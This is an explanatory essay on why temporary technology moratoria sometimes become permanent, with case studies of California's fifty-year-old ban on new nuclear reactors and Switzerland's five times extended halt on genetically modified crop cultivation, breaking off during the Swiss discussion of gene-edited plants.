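# How temporary technology moratoria become permanent bans

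## What a moratorium is and what counts as its becoming permanent

A moratorium suspends an activity, and those who impose it present the suspension as temporary. The word comes from the Latin *mora*, delay. In law it primarily means permission to put off an obligation such as repaying a debt, as in FindLaw's dictionary entry *Moratorium*, and more broadly any suspension of activity. Governments have applied moratoria to nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops, hydraulic fracturing for gas and, most recently, data centers. They usually promise to end the halt on a set date, or when a finding or new method arrives.

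Some halts have lasted far longer than that promise suggests. Rhode Island restricted new nuclear plants in 1974 and California did so in 1976, largely because the United States had no permanent repository for nuclear waste. Twelve more states followed. By 2026 a little under half of the fourteen had removed their restrictions, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* The age of the remaining restrictions does not determine whether they are mistakes, oversights or sound policy, though the two questions are hard to separate.

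### Moratoria, bans, licenses and pauses

Lawyers define a moratorium narrowly. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of 222 local moratoria on data centers, renewable energy and battery storage in the United States, defines a development moratorium as a temporary halt that accompanies an active planning process and addresses identified concerns. A halt that lacks any of these elements is a permanent ban, an arbitrary freeze or an indefinite delay. This definition works well for a county attorney but is less useful for studying permanence, because it rules out a permanent moratorium by definition. Under it, a halt that ran for thirty years while nobody studied anything would have stopped being a moratorium at some point.

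Ordinary usage is looser. The dictionary text in Encyclopedia.com's entry *Moratorium* defines the word as a temporary prohibition and illustrates it with an "indefinite moratorium" on drift nets. The looser sense is better here, so a moratorium need not have an end date, but its makers must have presented it as something short of a final decision.

A moratorium differs from a ban in being presented as temporary, not necessarily in how long it lasts, since legislatures can repeal a ban and a moratorium can outlive the people who voted for it. But supporters of a ban have not promised that it will end. Eric Lander and colleagues made this distinction in their 2019 call, reprinted by UNAM Global, for a moratorium on making genetically modified children. They said they did not mean a permanent ban, and proposed that nations voluntarily commit not to approve the practice unless certain conditions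 were met.

The Lander plan is also close to a voluntary pause, in which those able to carry out an activity agree to hold off and no outside authority compels them. Each nation would have kept the right to make its own decisions. A voluntary pause can collapse as soon as one party leaves, so it has less chance to become permanent unless someone writes it into law.

A licensing requirement lets anyone who meets its terms go ahead with the activity. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, cannot impose a moratorium under state law. In March 2025 it instead ended the automatic right to build data centers in key industrial districts and required a special exception for each one. Bommarito treats this as a change in the permanent rules, which seems right, since a developer with a good enough application can still build. The distinction is not always this clear.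 The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counts as moratoria both outright state bans on reactor construction and laws that require the legislature or voters in a referendum to approve a new plant. Those laws are formally approval procedures, but the alliance groups them with the bans because they limit or prevent new plants.

When authorities grant no approvals at all, the result is a de facto moratorium, a halt that no law declares. In 2018 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that both express and de facto moratoria on telecommunications equipment violate federal law because they effectively halt or suspend the acceptance, processing or approval of applications, according to Best Best & Krieger's *FCC Bans Moratoria on Communications Facilities Deployment*. In 2025 the FCC opened an inquiry into local obstacles to wireline networks, including delays in authorization. De facto moratoria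 are difficult to study because they have no adoption date, no stated reason and no promised end against which to measure an overrun.

### How moratoria are meant to end

Some moratoria have a set end date. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on discretionary environmental permits for data centers expected to draw more than 50 megawatts, as WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports. A bill introduced in South Dakota would stop construction until June 30, 2027, and one in Vermont would stop it until 2030.

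Other moratoria end when a condition is met. A South Carolina bill listed in the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* would bar local approval of data centers until the legislature adopts a "comprehensive oversight framework". A federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would halt new data centers until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence. People could disagree about whether a given law provided that protection.

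Moratoria with an end date differ from those with an end condition mainly in what happens if nobody acts. The first kind expires, while the second continues, however reasonable the condition looked when lawmakers wrote it. Moratoria with no stated end also continue by default, and they lack any agreed sign that it is time to lift them.

A review requirement is an intermediate type of limit. It requires someone to reconsider the moratorium by a set date, and its effect depends on whether the moratorium ends or continues if no one acts after that. California combines a review with a hard limit. A local emergency moratorium lasts 45 days and can be extended to a total of two years, and the locality must publish a written progress report ten days before it expires. The Lander proposal also combined types. It began with a fixed period, for which the group thought "five years might be appropriate",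 according to *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (2019), after which approvals would be subject to conditions.

Drafters often leave it vague when a moratorium ends. Of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed, 27.6% set a fixed period and 12.4% set a calendar date. Only 13.5% used the form Bommarito recommends, in which the moratorium ends on a set date or when permanent rules are adopted, whichever comes first.

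### What becomes of them

It is tempting to sort moratoria into those soon lifted and those later written into law as indefinite bans. Real outcomes are more varied.

Authorities may lift a moratorium early, let it lapse, or renew it. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its data center moratorium two weeks after adopting it, when a developer sued for $100 million, and turned to a development checklist. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025 and extended it twice, to June 2026. Authorities can renew a moratorium for years before it ends. Minnesota's temporary Depression-era moratorium on mortgage foreclosures lasted, with extensions, until 1942.

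A narrower rule may replace the moratorium, which is the intended outcome. East Wenatchee, Washington, adopted interim controls on cryptocurrency mining in March 2018 because of concerns about electricity demand and fire. It held workshops, consulted the local utility and in 2019 replaced the controls with permanent standards on location, noise and electrical capacity. Lawmakers may instead turn the halt itself into law with no end date, or do nothing while it stays in force after the reason for it has gone.

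Bommarito's data give some idea of the proportions, at least for small and recent cases. The data set's *Codebook* lists about 198 moratoria that had taken effect by April 2026. About 148 were still in force, including 11 that were past their original end date. Permanent ordinances had replaced 27, another 18 had lapsed with no documented replacement, and local boards had repealed 5. So permanent regulation had replaced slightly more than half of the 50 that had ended.

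These numbers are weak evidence that moratoria stay temporary. Of the 213 measures with recorded dates, 189 date from 2025 or the first months of 2026, so hardly any have had time to outlast their intended term. The "replaced" category includes both modest noise standards and rules so strict that nobody can build. These are also local measures whose length is limited by courts and state statutes, and national restraints on a technology are often not subject to such limits.

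### A test for hardening

A provisional restraint hardens when it stays in force after its stated term or reason has passed, or when it turns into an open-ended ban. As a working test, a restraint has hardened if it has long outlasted its stated term or reason and no new decision on the merits explains why it is still in force.

"Wide margin" is deliberately loose, but land-use law gives a sense of scale. The median moratorium in Bommarito's inventory has an initial term of 365 days. In a 2002 case about building near Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court declined to treat 32 months of moratoria as an automatic taking of property, but warned that moratoria longer than a year deserve "special skepticism". A one-year pause that runs for eighteen months because the planners are slow is merely late, while one still in place after ten years has effectively become permanent. When a moratorium has a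 reason but no term, the overrun is measured from when the reason lapses, and opponents and defenders will usually disagree about when that was.

A fresh decision is required because an outsider cannot tell whether an old ban is still in force for good reasons or through neglect. A North Carolina statute, described in the UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button*, is meant to distinguish the two. It requires a local government that adopts a moratorium to state the problem, the alternatives it considered and why they were inadequate, an end date with a justification, and a schedule of work. The government may extend the moratorium only if it has taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it proposed and new facts or conditions warrant more time. If sued, it must show that it complied.

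Requiring new facts is too strict as a general test of judgment. If a hazard was real in 1990 and has not changed since, there may be no new facts, but keeping the restraint may still be correct. A better test is whether someone with the power to lift the restraint has examined the current evidence and would impose it today if it did not already exist. This is harder to verify than a vote, because a legislature can renew a measure every year without examining it, and an agency can review a measure seriously and leave it unchanged.

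An example from outside technology meets one part of the test but not the other. *The Regulatory Ratchet* (Lee 2019) begins the history of American health insurance with wartime caps on wages. Employers who could not raise pay offered insurance instead, and a 1942 law excluded most of it from employees' taxable income. The tax advantage outlasted the wage controls that had made it attractive. But in 1954 Congress wrote it into the tax code, partly to stop similar employees from being taxed differently. Whether or not that was a good decision, it had a reason of its own, so inertia alone does not explain the policy after 1954.

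The 1973 US rule against civil supersonic flight over land is harder to classify. It had no end date, and regulators never called it a moratorium. It could still count as one because it rested on uncertainty about how much sonic boom people on the ground would accept. Nobody could measure that adequately at the time, and better measurement could remove the basis for the rule. But nearly every safety rule rests partly on ignorance, and a definition that turned all of them into moratoria would be useless. A reasonable definition includes a rule when missing knowledge was a main reason for adopting it, and excludes it when regulators would have adopted it anyway. The supersonic rule is then a borderline case, because without an end date it can qualify only through the reason for its adoption.

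### The ratchet, and why restraints might stick

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economist Robert Higgs, gives the best-known general account of temporary measures that persist. Higgs argued that government expands in wars and depressions and then shrinks again, but not all the way back, a pattern he called the ratchet effect. In an essay for the online library Econlib, he gives New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, as an example of a wartime power that remained in peacetime law. Whether those controls hardened in the sense used above depends on whether lawmakers later chose them again for peacetime reasons, which the example does not establish.

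According to Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, some emergency agencies and laws remain after a crisis, but the most important lasting change is in the public's political expectations. Lawyers had already applied the ratchet image to ordinary regulation. In 1983, DeLong's *Repealing Rules* described half a century of American regulation as mostly a one-way ratchet, in which officials asked what controls to add and rarely which to remove.

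Lee gives further reasons why regulations persist. The costs of a regulation are spread thinly across a large, unorganized group, most of whom never learn that the regulation is the cause. Those who benefit know it, and so do the lawyers and suppliers who serve them. Regulators also have little wish to reverse course. When the regulation causes trouble, the easiest response is to add another. Lee claims that regulation "almost always" begets more regulation, which is a much stronger claim than his handful of health care examples can establish.

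The ratchet idea faces serious objections. Writing about constitutional powers in wartime, Posner and Vermeule (2003) complained in *Accommodating Emergencies* that ratchet theories offer no mechanism that lets powers rise but keeps them from falling. They added that a ratchet, if one exists, is not clearly a bad thing. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* raised the more empirical objection that rules in finance, for example, have tended to weaken under pressure from special interests.

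Hardening can survive these objections because it requires only that one restraint stay in place, whereas a ratchet requires regulation as a whole to grow. *Sticky Regulations* (Nielson 2017) discusses the procedures that delay federal agencies and sometimes defeat their plans altogether. Since repealing a rule is also an agency action, these procedures can protect old rules as well as obstruct new ones. That would explain why an open-ended rule persists, but not why a moratorium with an expiry date does, because somebody has to act to extend it and delay can let it expire.

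So no single mechanism will cover every case. The candidates are these:

- The lifting condition, the event or finding that a moratorium names as its end, may be one that nobody bound by the moratorium can bring about.
- Lawmakers may keep extending a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless they renew it.
- Repeal may fail at a veto point, a person or body whose agreement any change in the law needs, while a rider, a provision attached to a spending bill, carries the ban from one year to the next.
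- The burden of proof, the rule about which side must produce the evidence and loses if it cannot, may fall on those who want the activity to resume.
- A ban may cause evidence starvation by preventing the trials or use that would produce the evidence needed to lift it.
- A constituency, a group that gains from the policy and is organized to defend it, may grow up around the restraint.
- People may take the existence of a ban as a sign that the technology is dangerous.
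- Officials may expect more blame for harm that follows lifting a restriction than for benefits lost by keeping it.

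## Conditions for lifting that no one can meet: US state bans on new reactors

The body that imposed a moratorium can sometimes meet the condition for lifting it. A county that stops data centers until it has new zoning rules, for example, can write the rules. Other conditions depend on somebody else. Several American states that restricted new reactors tied the end of the ban to a permanent federal method of waste disposal. Meeting that condition is physically possible, but the governors, legislatures, utilities and residents of those states cannot do it themselves.

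California's ban is now fifty years old and is the best documented of these.

### What California's law requires

Reactor operators must periodically replace their fuel, and the spent fuel is intensely radioactive. For many years the industry expected to reprocess it by separating out the usable uranium and plutonium, so it built pools at the plants for only short-term storage. Reprocessing did not develop as expected, and the pools began to fill. By 1983 about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had accumulated nationally, according to *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court decision on California's law.

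Proposition 15, a 1976 California ballot initiative, would have barred new reactors unless, among other things, there was a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste. Before the vote, the legislature passed alternative bills that would take effect only if the initiative failed. Voters rejected the initiative that June.

The central provision is the California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019). It bars the California Energy Commission, which certifies the state's larger thermal power plants, from certifying a new fission plant until the commission finds that the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level waste. The commission must then report its finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding by majority vote. If the commission reconsiders and reaffirms the finding,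 only a statute passed by both houses can override it. The commission may accept applications in the meantime.

So a positive finding requires a federal agency to act, the state commission to agree, and neither house of the legislature to object. The condition is milder than people usually suppose in one respect: under the section's express terms, no repository has to be open, and an approved and demonstrated method would be enough.

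A companion section, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers only plants that require the reprocessing of fuel rods, though legislative summaries tend to describe it as a second ban on every new plant. Plants that require reprocessing must wait until the federal government has approved a technology for fuel reprocessing plants. The commission must also find, plant by plant, that there will be enough capacity to reprocess or store the fuel by the time the plant needs it. For a reactor designed to use its fuel once, the obstacle is therefore the finding on permanent disposal.

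Both sections exempt four units that utilities already had under way, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre.

### Why the commission has never made the finding

The legislature told the commission to report by January 1978 whether it could make the findings, and the commission reported that it could not. Three utilities asked it to reconsider. It refused in March, in an order that Ryan (1978), in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, forwarded to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission called its January conclusion only advisory, said it expected significant developments in the near future, and promised to look again as the federal program advanced. The milestones it listed were environmental standards for disposal and repository design criteria in 1978 or 1979, and an experimental repository in New Mexico by the 1980s.

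The commission again said no in 2005, as the Sacramento Bee columnist Wiegand (2007) recounts in *Nuke power*. As of June 2026, neither the commission nor the NRC had ever found that a disposal technology had been demonstrated or approved, according to *AB 2647* (2026), the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of the bill described below.

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set up a federal program to find and build repositories. Congress amended it in 1987 to direct the Department of Energy to study Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and later let work proceed over the state's objections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Policy* (2004). The law required the government to begin taking spent fuel by 1998. The government missed that date and then a target of 2010, and the department had no announced schedule, according to a later edition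 of the report. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the license application, and Congress cut off the project's funding the following year. The country then seemed further from a repository than it had been in 1998, according to KQED's *California's Nuclear Burden* (2011).

The Senate committee blames technical and legal challenges, poor management, licensing delays, weak quality assurance and rising costs. California could do little about any of these problems. Its members of Congress had votes, but the state had no authority over the department, the site or Nevada.

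Congress once came close to ending the ban without building anything. While drafting the 1982 act, the Senate adopted, without debate, an amendment by Senator James McClure declaring that the act itself satisfied any legal requirement for approved disposal technology. Witnesses at House hearings urged members to drop the language so that it would not affect the pending lawsuit over California's law. The House committee left it out, and the final act followed the House version. The episode, which the Supreme Court recounts, suggests that the condition is not purely a matter of engineering, since one sentence in a federal statute might have satisfied it, at least on paper.

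### The Supreme Court and the economic reading

Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that federal atomic energy law overrode California's ban. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal. In April 1983 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the ban could stand, though two disagreed with part of the reasoning.

The majority held that the federal government alone regulates radiation safety, while states decide whether they need more power, what kind of plant should supply it and what it should cost. A state moratorium based on safety would therefore intrude on federal authority and be void. California said its reason was economic, because without a disposal method spent fuel could accumulate, force reactors to close and leave ratepayers with unpredictable bills. A committee of the state assembly had described the waste problem in 1976 as "largely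 economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related".

The utilities thought the law's stated economic purpose was a pretext, and they had some evidence. Proposition 15, from which the law grew, had mentioned harm to the land and people of California, and a companion provision called for a study of underground reactors to protect public health. But the Court accepted the stated purpose without searching for the legislature's true motive. It reasoned that legislators vote for a bill for many different reasons, and that a state that wanted to stop reactors could in any case refuse them one at a time on economic grounds. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, thought an inquiry into motive was unnecessary because he believed a state could refuse reactors even out of fear of a meltdown.

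The appeals court had upheld the law partly because California left the judgment of any disposal method to federal officials and asked only whether an approved method existed. Proposition 15 would have had the state judge a method's safety, and under the Court's reasoning that would probably have made it invalid. Relying on federal approval therefore helped the ban survive in court, but it also put the ban's end beyond the state's control. California had other options. It could have set its own economic test, such as a ceiling on projected costs, and applied it to each proposal.

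### A halt whose author could end it

The NRC faced the same waste problem but did not stop licensing reactors. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked it to halt licensing until it had determined that high-level waste could be disposed of permanently. The NRC refused, citing progress toward a repository and the availability of storage in the meantime. It later formalized that position in a set of findings known as "waste confidence".

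In 2012 a federal appeals court struck those findings down, chiefly because the NRC had not properly examined what would happen if no repository ever opened. The agency stopped issuing final reactor licenses while it redid the work. In August 2014 it adopted a new rule, supported by an environmental study that included indefinite storage, and resumed licensing even though there was still no repository or prospect of one.

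This halt and California's both arose from the missing repository, but this one lasted about two years and California's has lasted fifty. The NRC only had to produce an analysis, and it had the staff, authority and incentive to do so. The drawback is that an agency that can satisfy a condition by rewriting its findings may do so without changing the underlying problem. *Let's find a solution for Nuclear Waste in California* (2015), a letter from the campaign group Citizens' Oversight, made roughly that complaint, arguing that the agency had turned power plants into waste sites for decades or centuries.

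### States that stopped waiting

State legislatures could also end their own bans whenever they had the votes. Of the fourteen states that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance counts as having restricted construction, Wisconsin was the first to repeal its restrictions, in 2016. It had required, among other things, that a licensed facility be available with enough room for the state's high-level waste. The legislature dropped that requirement even though nothing had changed at Yucca Mountain to prompt the repeal.

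Kentucky followed in 2017 but kept a condition on waste, replacing permanent disposal with storage under plans that the NRC approves. New Jersey similarly changed its law in 2026 to accept approved storage instead of disposal. A developer can meet this kind of condition by designing a storage system and getting it approved. These two cases suggest that a legislature still worried about waste can replace a condition no one can meet with an achievable one, rather than dropping the condition entirely.

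Montana voters had required a statewide vote on any new nuclear plant, a restriction that did not depend on the federal government in the same way. The legislature removed that requirement in 2021. West Virginia repealed its ban in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors under a 2023 law. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill allowing large ones, which the governor signed in January 2026.

Six repeals in ten years would leave eight of the fourteen states with restrictions, including California. In 2025, Minnesota also still had a ban on new plants, with no condition for lifting it, and Oregon still required both a licensed federal repository and the approval of the state's voters.

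The alliance attributes the repeals to rising demand for electricity, climate targets and hopes of economic development. If that is right, legislators changed their minds because the bans' drawbacks had grown, even though the reason for the bans, the lack of a waste repository, remained.

### California's exemption becomes a study

In California, the attempt to end the ban turned into a request for information. Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced AB 2647 on February 20, 2026. The original version would have exempted advanced reactors from both the reprocessing and the disposal findings, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service.

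A narrower bill, AB 1757, would have exempted "microreactors", fission plants made up of units of 20 megawatts or less. It failed in the Assembly's natural resources committee on April 6 by 4 votes to 9, according to PolicyRisk's *AB 1757* (2026). Ten days later, Calderon's bill was amended to order a study instead of granting an exemption, a change covered in ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). The same committee then approved the amended bill 11 to 1, and the utilities committee approved it 16 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 2647* (2026).

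Opponents, including Sierra Club California and two chapters of Physicians for Social Responsibility, still objected that the study as drafted would be biased and incomplete, and that the time allowed was too short. The Senate committee agreed with them about the deadline and the need to count the cost of keeping nuclear fuel secure. The bill's final text reflects both points. The Assembly gave final approval in August by 71 votes to 1, and the governor signed the bill on September 30.

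The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) reproduces, gives the Energy Commission until January 1, 2028. The commission must assess whether new reactors in California could supply electricity cost-effectively and help the state reach its target of 100 percent zero-carbon electricity by 2045. It has to consider:

- the cost of the whole electricity system, its reliability and the time needed to build;
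- routes for managing and disposing of waste, including advanced fuel cycles;
- what ratepayers, taxpayers and private companies would pay to manage spent fuel, compared with the waste costs of other kinds of generation;
- environmental and public health effects, possible sites and the security of fuel;
- recommended changes to state law, including the two sections that contain the ban.

The last item matters most here because it makes the commission reconsider the condition itself, after decades of only judging whether it had been met. The act also lets state agencies evaluate nuclear power in their long-term planning despite the ban. Calderon told the Senate committee that state agencies had accepted in a 2021 report that nuclear power counts as clean energy under the 2045 target, but had left it out of their modeling because of the moratorium.

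The act does not change what anyone may build. It refers to reactors that the state might permit after "amendments" to the two sections, but it does not amend them. A legislature that would not pass an exemption passed a study almost unanimously. Legislators may want facts before a hard vote, or they may have found an easy way to postpone one. Calderon gave the first reason in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (2026), where she said that the study would provide the information needed "to make a new choice". If the report arrives in 2028 and the legislature debates its recommendations, California will have its first new decision on the merits in a long time.

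### The case that the condition is sincere

Defenders of these laws can reasonably argue that the condition was not a disguised permanent ban, because it looked achievable in 1976. The drafters required only an approved method of waste disposal, not a working repository. The Energy Commission's 1978 order anticipated federal progress within a few years, and Congress soon afterward promised more than the condition required by setting 1998 as the date for taking waste.

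The underlying problem also remains. Mariotte (2005), writing to the commission on behalf of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, cited the state's own consultants, who could not conclude that Yucca Mountain would ever operate. He argued that a central storage site would not satisfy the law either, because "a temporary storage facility is a far cry from disposal". The statute supports him, since it defines disposal as permanent and terminal. Nucleation Capital, which invests in nuclear companies, has petitioned the commission to treat the legislature's original concerns as satisfied, arguing that better storage and possible reuse of the fuel have made waste manageable. That may be a good reason to change the law, but it is a weak interpretation of the current text.

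The two sides disagree mainly about the economics. In 2026, opponents of AB 2647 quoted the Court's 1983 decision, which said that nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the federal government had settled on a method. The government still has not settled on one, and a new reactor would add to disposal costs that are still unknown.

But the second part of the 1976 worry, that full storage pools would force reactors to shut, now looks mistaken. The closures in the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) had other causes: earthquake risk at Humboldt Bay, a referendum at Rancho Seco, and worn steam generator tubes at San Onofre. The owners of closed plants now keep spent fuel on site in dry casks, sealed containers that need no pool. The utilities can estimate what this storage costs, but not how long they will have to pay for it.

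Under the test set out earlier, California's ban is a doubtful case of hardening. It had no end date to overrun, and its reason, read literally, still holds because no approved disposal method exists. If the reason is read as a concern about unpredictable costs and sudden closures, it has partly lapsed, and until 2026 nobody with power over the law had asked the state's experts whether what remained was enough to justify the ban. The legislature did have chances to reconsider. For instance, Wiegand reports that the Assembly killed a repeal bill in 2007, though rejecting a bill in committee falls far short of examining the evidence and choosing the ban again.

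Even a sincere condition can be badly designed. The drafters of the 1976 law let either house of the legislature object if the federal government approved a method it disliked, but they made no plan for the federal government doing nothing. A clause requiring a new vote after, say, fifteen years would have protected the state against hasty construction just as well, and the ban's supporters would have had to defend it in 1991.

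### How many reactors the bans prevented

No one seems to have produced a credible count, and the number may be small. California's ban did not stop the state's four exempt units, which all began operating between 1983 and 1986.

The best evidence that the law stopped other plants comes from the lawsuit. The trial court found that the law, together with the commission's failure to make the findings, had made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk". It also found that the utilities would revive their plans if the law and related provisions were struck down. Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before filing a first notice with the state. In a related case, an engineer hired to work on a proposed plant lost his job when its backers abandoned it.

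However, the same record suggests that winning the case would not have led directly to construction. Neither utility had an application pending when the case reached the appeals court. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the utilities said they would not try again in California until the courts had struck down most of the state's certification system, of which the waste rule was only one part. The justices gave that statement little weight. Utilities in states without bans also stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, partly because of rising costs, slowing demand for electricity and federal licensing.

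The repeals also don't show whether the bans kept reactors from being built. Wisconsin repealed its ban ten years ago and has no new reactor in operation, but this is limited evidence because the trial court in the California case found that a new reactor needed 12 to 14 years of advance planning. A fair guess is that the state bans prevented a few plants at most in their first thirty years, and possibly none that utilities would have finished.

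The bans may have lasted partly because they had so little effect. While nobody wanted to build, repeal offered legislators little and could start a fight with organized opponents. The situation has since changed. Southern California Edison, the state's building trades unions and a group of publicly owned utilities all supported the 2026 study, and a reactor developer, Radiant Industries, had backed the earlier version of the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026). The ban probably prevents more now than it did in 1986, when almost nobody still wanted to build a reactor.

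## Expiry dates that keep being extended: Switzerland's halt on genetically modified crops

Unlike California's 1976 law on reactors, a law with a sunset clause needs another vote to stay in force. Before it expires, supporters of the restriction must win a majority again and make their case on the evidence available by then. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), thought such laws especially suited to newly recognized risks, because legislators will know more when they vote again.

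In 2005, Swiss voters halted commercial cultivation of genetically modified (GM) crops for five years, and scientists used the time to study the crops. The halt now runs to the end of 2030, twenty-five years after it began, and parliament could still extend it a sixth time.

### What voters approved in 2005

The halt began as a popular initiative, a proposal to amend the federal constitution that goes to a national vote if its backers collect enough signatures. Initiatives seldom pass, since they need a majority of both the voters and the cantons, the country's member states. This one came from environmental, consumer and farming groups and won 55.6% of the vote on November 27, 2005, as Times Higher Education (2005) reported. Every canton voted yes, according to SAG (2025), an alliance that campaigns against genetic engineering in farming. The government and parliament had both recommended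 a no vote because they considered the existing law safe enough and feared that a ban would hurt Swiss research.

Under the Gene Technology Act, in force since 2004, anyone marketing a GM organism needs a federal license. The moratorium suspended this licensing for GM farm animals and for GM seeds and plants meant for farming, forestry and gardening. Laboratory and greenhouse work and licensed field trials could continue, and the moratorium never covered medicines, food or animal feed. Switzerland has authorized one GM soybean and three GM maize varieties as food or feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the SECB, the government's expert committee on biosafety. Swiss farmers may therefore feed their cattle imported GM maize, but they may not grow it.

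The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), a dispatch from the national executive to parliament, says research was exempt so that scientists could study the risks and potential of GM organisms before the moratorium ran out. The government also meant to use the five years to write rules protecting conventional farms. But according to the dispatch, the sponsors mainly wanted to let Swiss farmers market themselves as GM-free and to respect the public's dislike of GM food. Research could hardly affect either aim.

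### Five extensions

Parliament first extended the moratorium in March 2010, moving it from the constitution into the Gene Technology Act. Supporters had needed to collect signatures and win a double majority to create the original halt. As an ordinary law, the extension needed only parliament's approval unless opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum.

| Adopted | New end date | Main reason given |
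|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | November 27, 2013 | Results of a national research program were still to come |
| March 2013 | November 27, 2017 | Public hostility to GM crops, and GM-free farming as a mark of quality |
| June 2017 | December 31, 2021 | The same two reasons |
| March 2022 | December 31, 2025 | Time to decide how the law should treat new breeding techniques |
| June 2025 | December 31, 2030 | Time to finish a delayed law on those techniques |

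Large majorities backed the latest extension. In March 2025 the National Council, the lower house, approved it by 153 votes to 42 with one abstention, according to bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). The committees that prepared it had backed it by 17 votes to 6 in the lower house and 11 to 1 in the upper house.

### The research program and what followed it

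After the 2005 vote, Switzerland set up National Research Program 59 (NRP 59) to study the benefits and risks of GM plants. It was due to report in mid-2012, a year and a half after the moratorium would have ended. By May 2008 the government was planning an extension to cover the gap, according to *Switzerland to Extend GMO Ban* (2008), a notice from ISAAA, a nonprofit that supplies information on crop biotechnology. According to the notice, the government believed that only NRP 59's results could provide a basis for new rules on growing GM crops.

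The government also saw no reason to lift the ban, since it had caused no trouble for farming, research or foreign relations. Three years earlier, the same government had urged voters to reject the moratorium. It had moved from asking for a good enough reason to stop GM crops to asking for one to allow them, a shift that a sunset clause is supposed to prevent. The parliamentary committee reasoned similarly in 2010, when most members thought an extension would bring "no serious scientific disadvantage", according to ISAAA's *Switzerland Extends Moratorium on GM Crops* (2010).

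NRP 59 published its conclusions in 2012. Its researchers found no evidence that the GM plants they studied harmed health or the environment, and they expected the economic gains for Swiss farms to be modest. The following March, parliament extended the moratorium by four years as part of a general farm policy bill. Parliament's stated reasons were that the public disliked GM crops and that GM-free production was a selling point for Swiss agriculture. Neither reason depended on the crops being unsafe, so it did not have to dispute the findings.

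The finding on safety weakened the case for the halt, but the finding on economic gains suggested that Switzerland would lose little by keeping it. Legislators who read both could reasonably have chosen to wait, so it would be too simple to say that parliament ignored the science. But the episode casts doubt on the idea that the moratorium was there to allow time for research. The 2010 extension had rested on that idea, and when the results came, the moratorium continued for other reasons.

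Parliament at first allowed for the moratorium to end. The 2013 law told the government to write rules on coexistence, meaning how GM and conventional crops could be grown in the same country without mixing. In June 2016 the government proposed such rules, along with special zones for GM cultivation. It would work out a full legal framework if consumers became more accepting and farmers showed real interest, according to *Legal bases and requirements*, a page from the federal environment office (BAFU). In 2017 parliament clearly rejected the zones and the rules, extended the moratorium again and removed the instruction to write coexistence rules. The moratorium was therefore again due to expire with no agreed way to keep the two kinds of crop apart, which was itself an argument for extending it.

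### New techniques and a late law

By the fourth extension, the debate had shifted to genome-edited plants. The GM crops of 2005 were mostly transgenic, meaning they carried genes from another species. Genome editing, which spread after researchers described the CRISPR/Cas9 system in 2012, lets breeders make small changes at chosen points in a plant's own DNA. Standard tests often cannot distinguish such a change from a natural mutation. The Swiss government nevertheless took the position in 2018 that the new methods were legally genetic engineering, so the moratorium covered them too.

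In its 2021 dispatch, the Swiss Federal Council argued for extending the halt by another four years because there was no political consensus on ending it, public attitudes had not changed since 2016, and there were too few data to assess the new gene-edited plants. The dispatch also noted that farmers in the United States and South America had been growing gene-edited plants for about ten years. The national research programme NRP 59 had been meant to supply evidence on older genetically modified crops, and the government now wanted similar evidence on gene-edited plants.

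This time parliament also required the government to submit a draft law by mid-2024 for licensing some of the new plants according to their risk. That deadline would have given parliament time to debate the draft before the moratorium ended in 2025. The government first postponed the draft to mid-2025, mainly because it wanted to study the European Commission's proposal on the same plants. It then decided to write a separate act and moved the date to early 2026. *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), a report by the National Council's science and education committee, proposed extending the moratorium by two years to cover the gap.

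The committee wrote that its extension should not delay the new law. The government asked for five years instead of two, and the committee agreed. The business federation economiesuisse complained that the government had so far failed to carry out a clear instruction from parliament. The complaint seems fair. The 2025 expiry date had been the main source of pressure on the government, and when the government missed its deadline, parliament postponed the expiry date by longer than the government's delay.

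The draft act was out for consultation from April 2 to July 9, 2025, according to a fact sheet from scienceindustries (2025), the chemical and pharmaceutical industry association. The Swiss federal government explained in the accompanying report that the act would cover plants bred with the new techniques that contain no transgenic material and offer some added value to farming, the environment or consumers. The added-value condition is unusual because even a safe plant would fail it if it offered no such benefit. The biosafety committee (EFBS in German) feared that the act would make nothing easier in practice and wanted Swiss rules to match the EU's.

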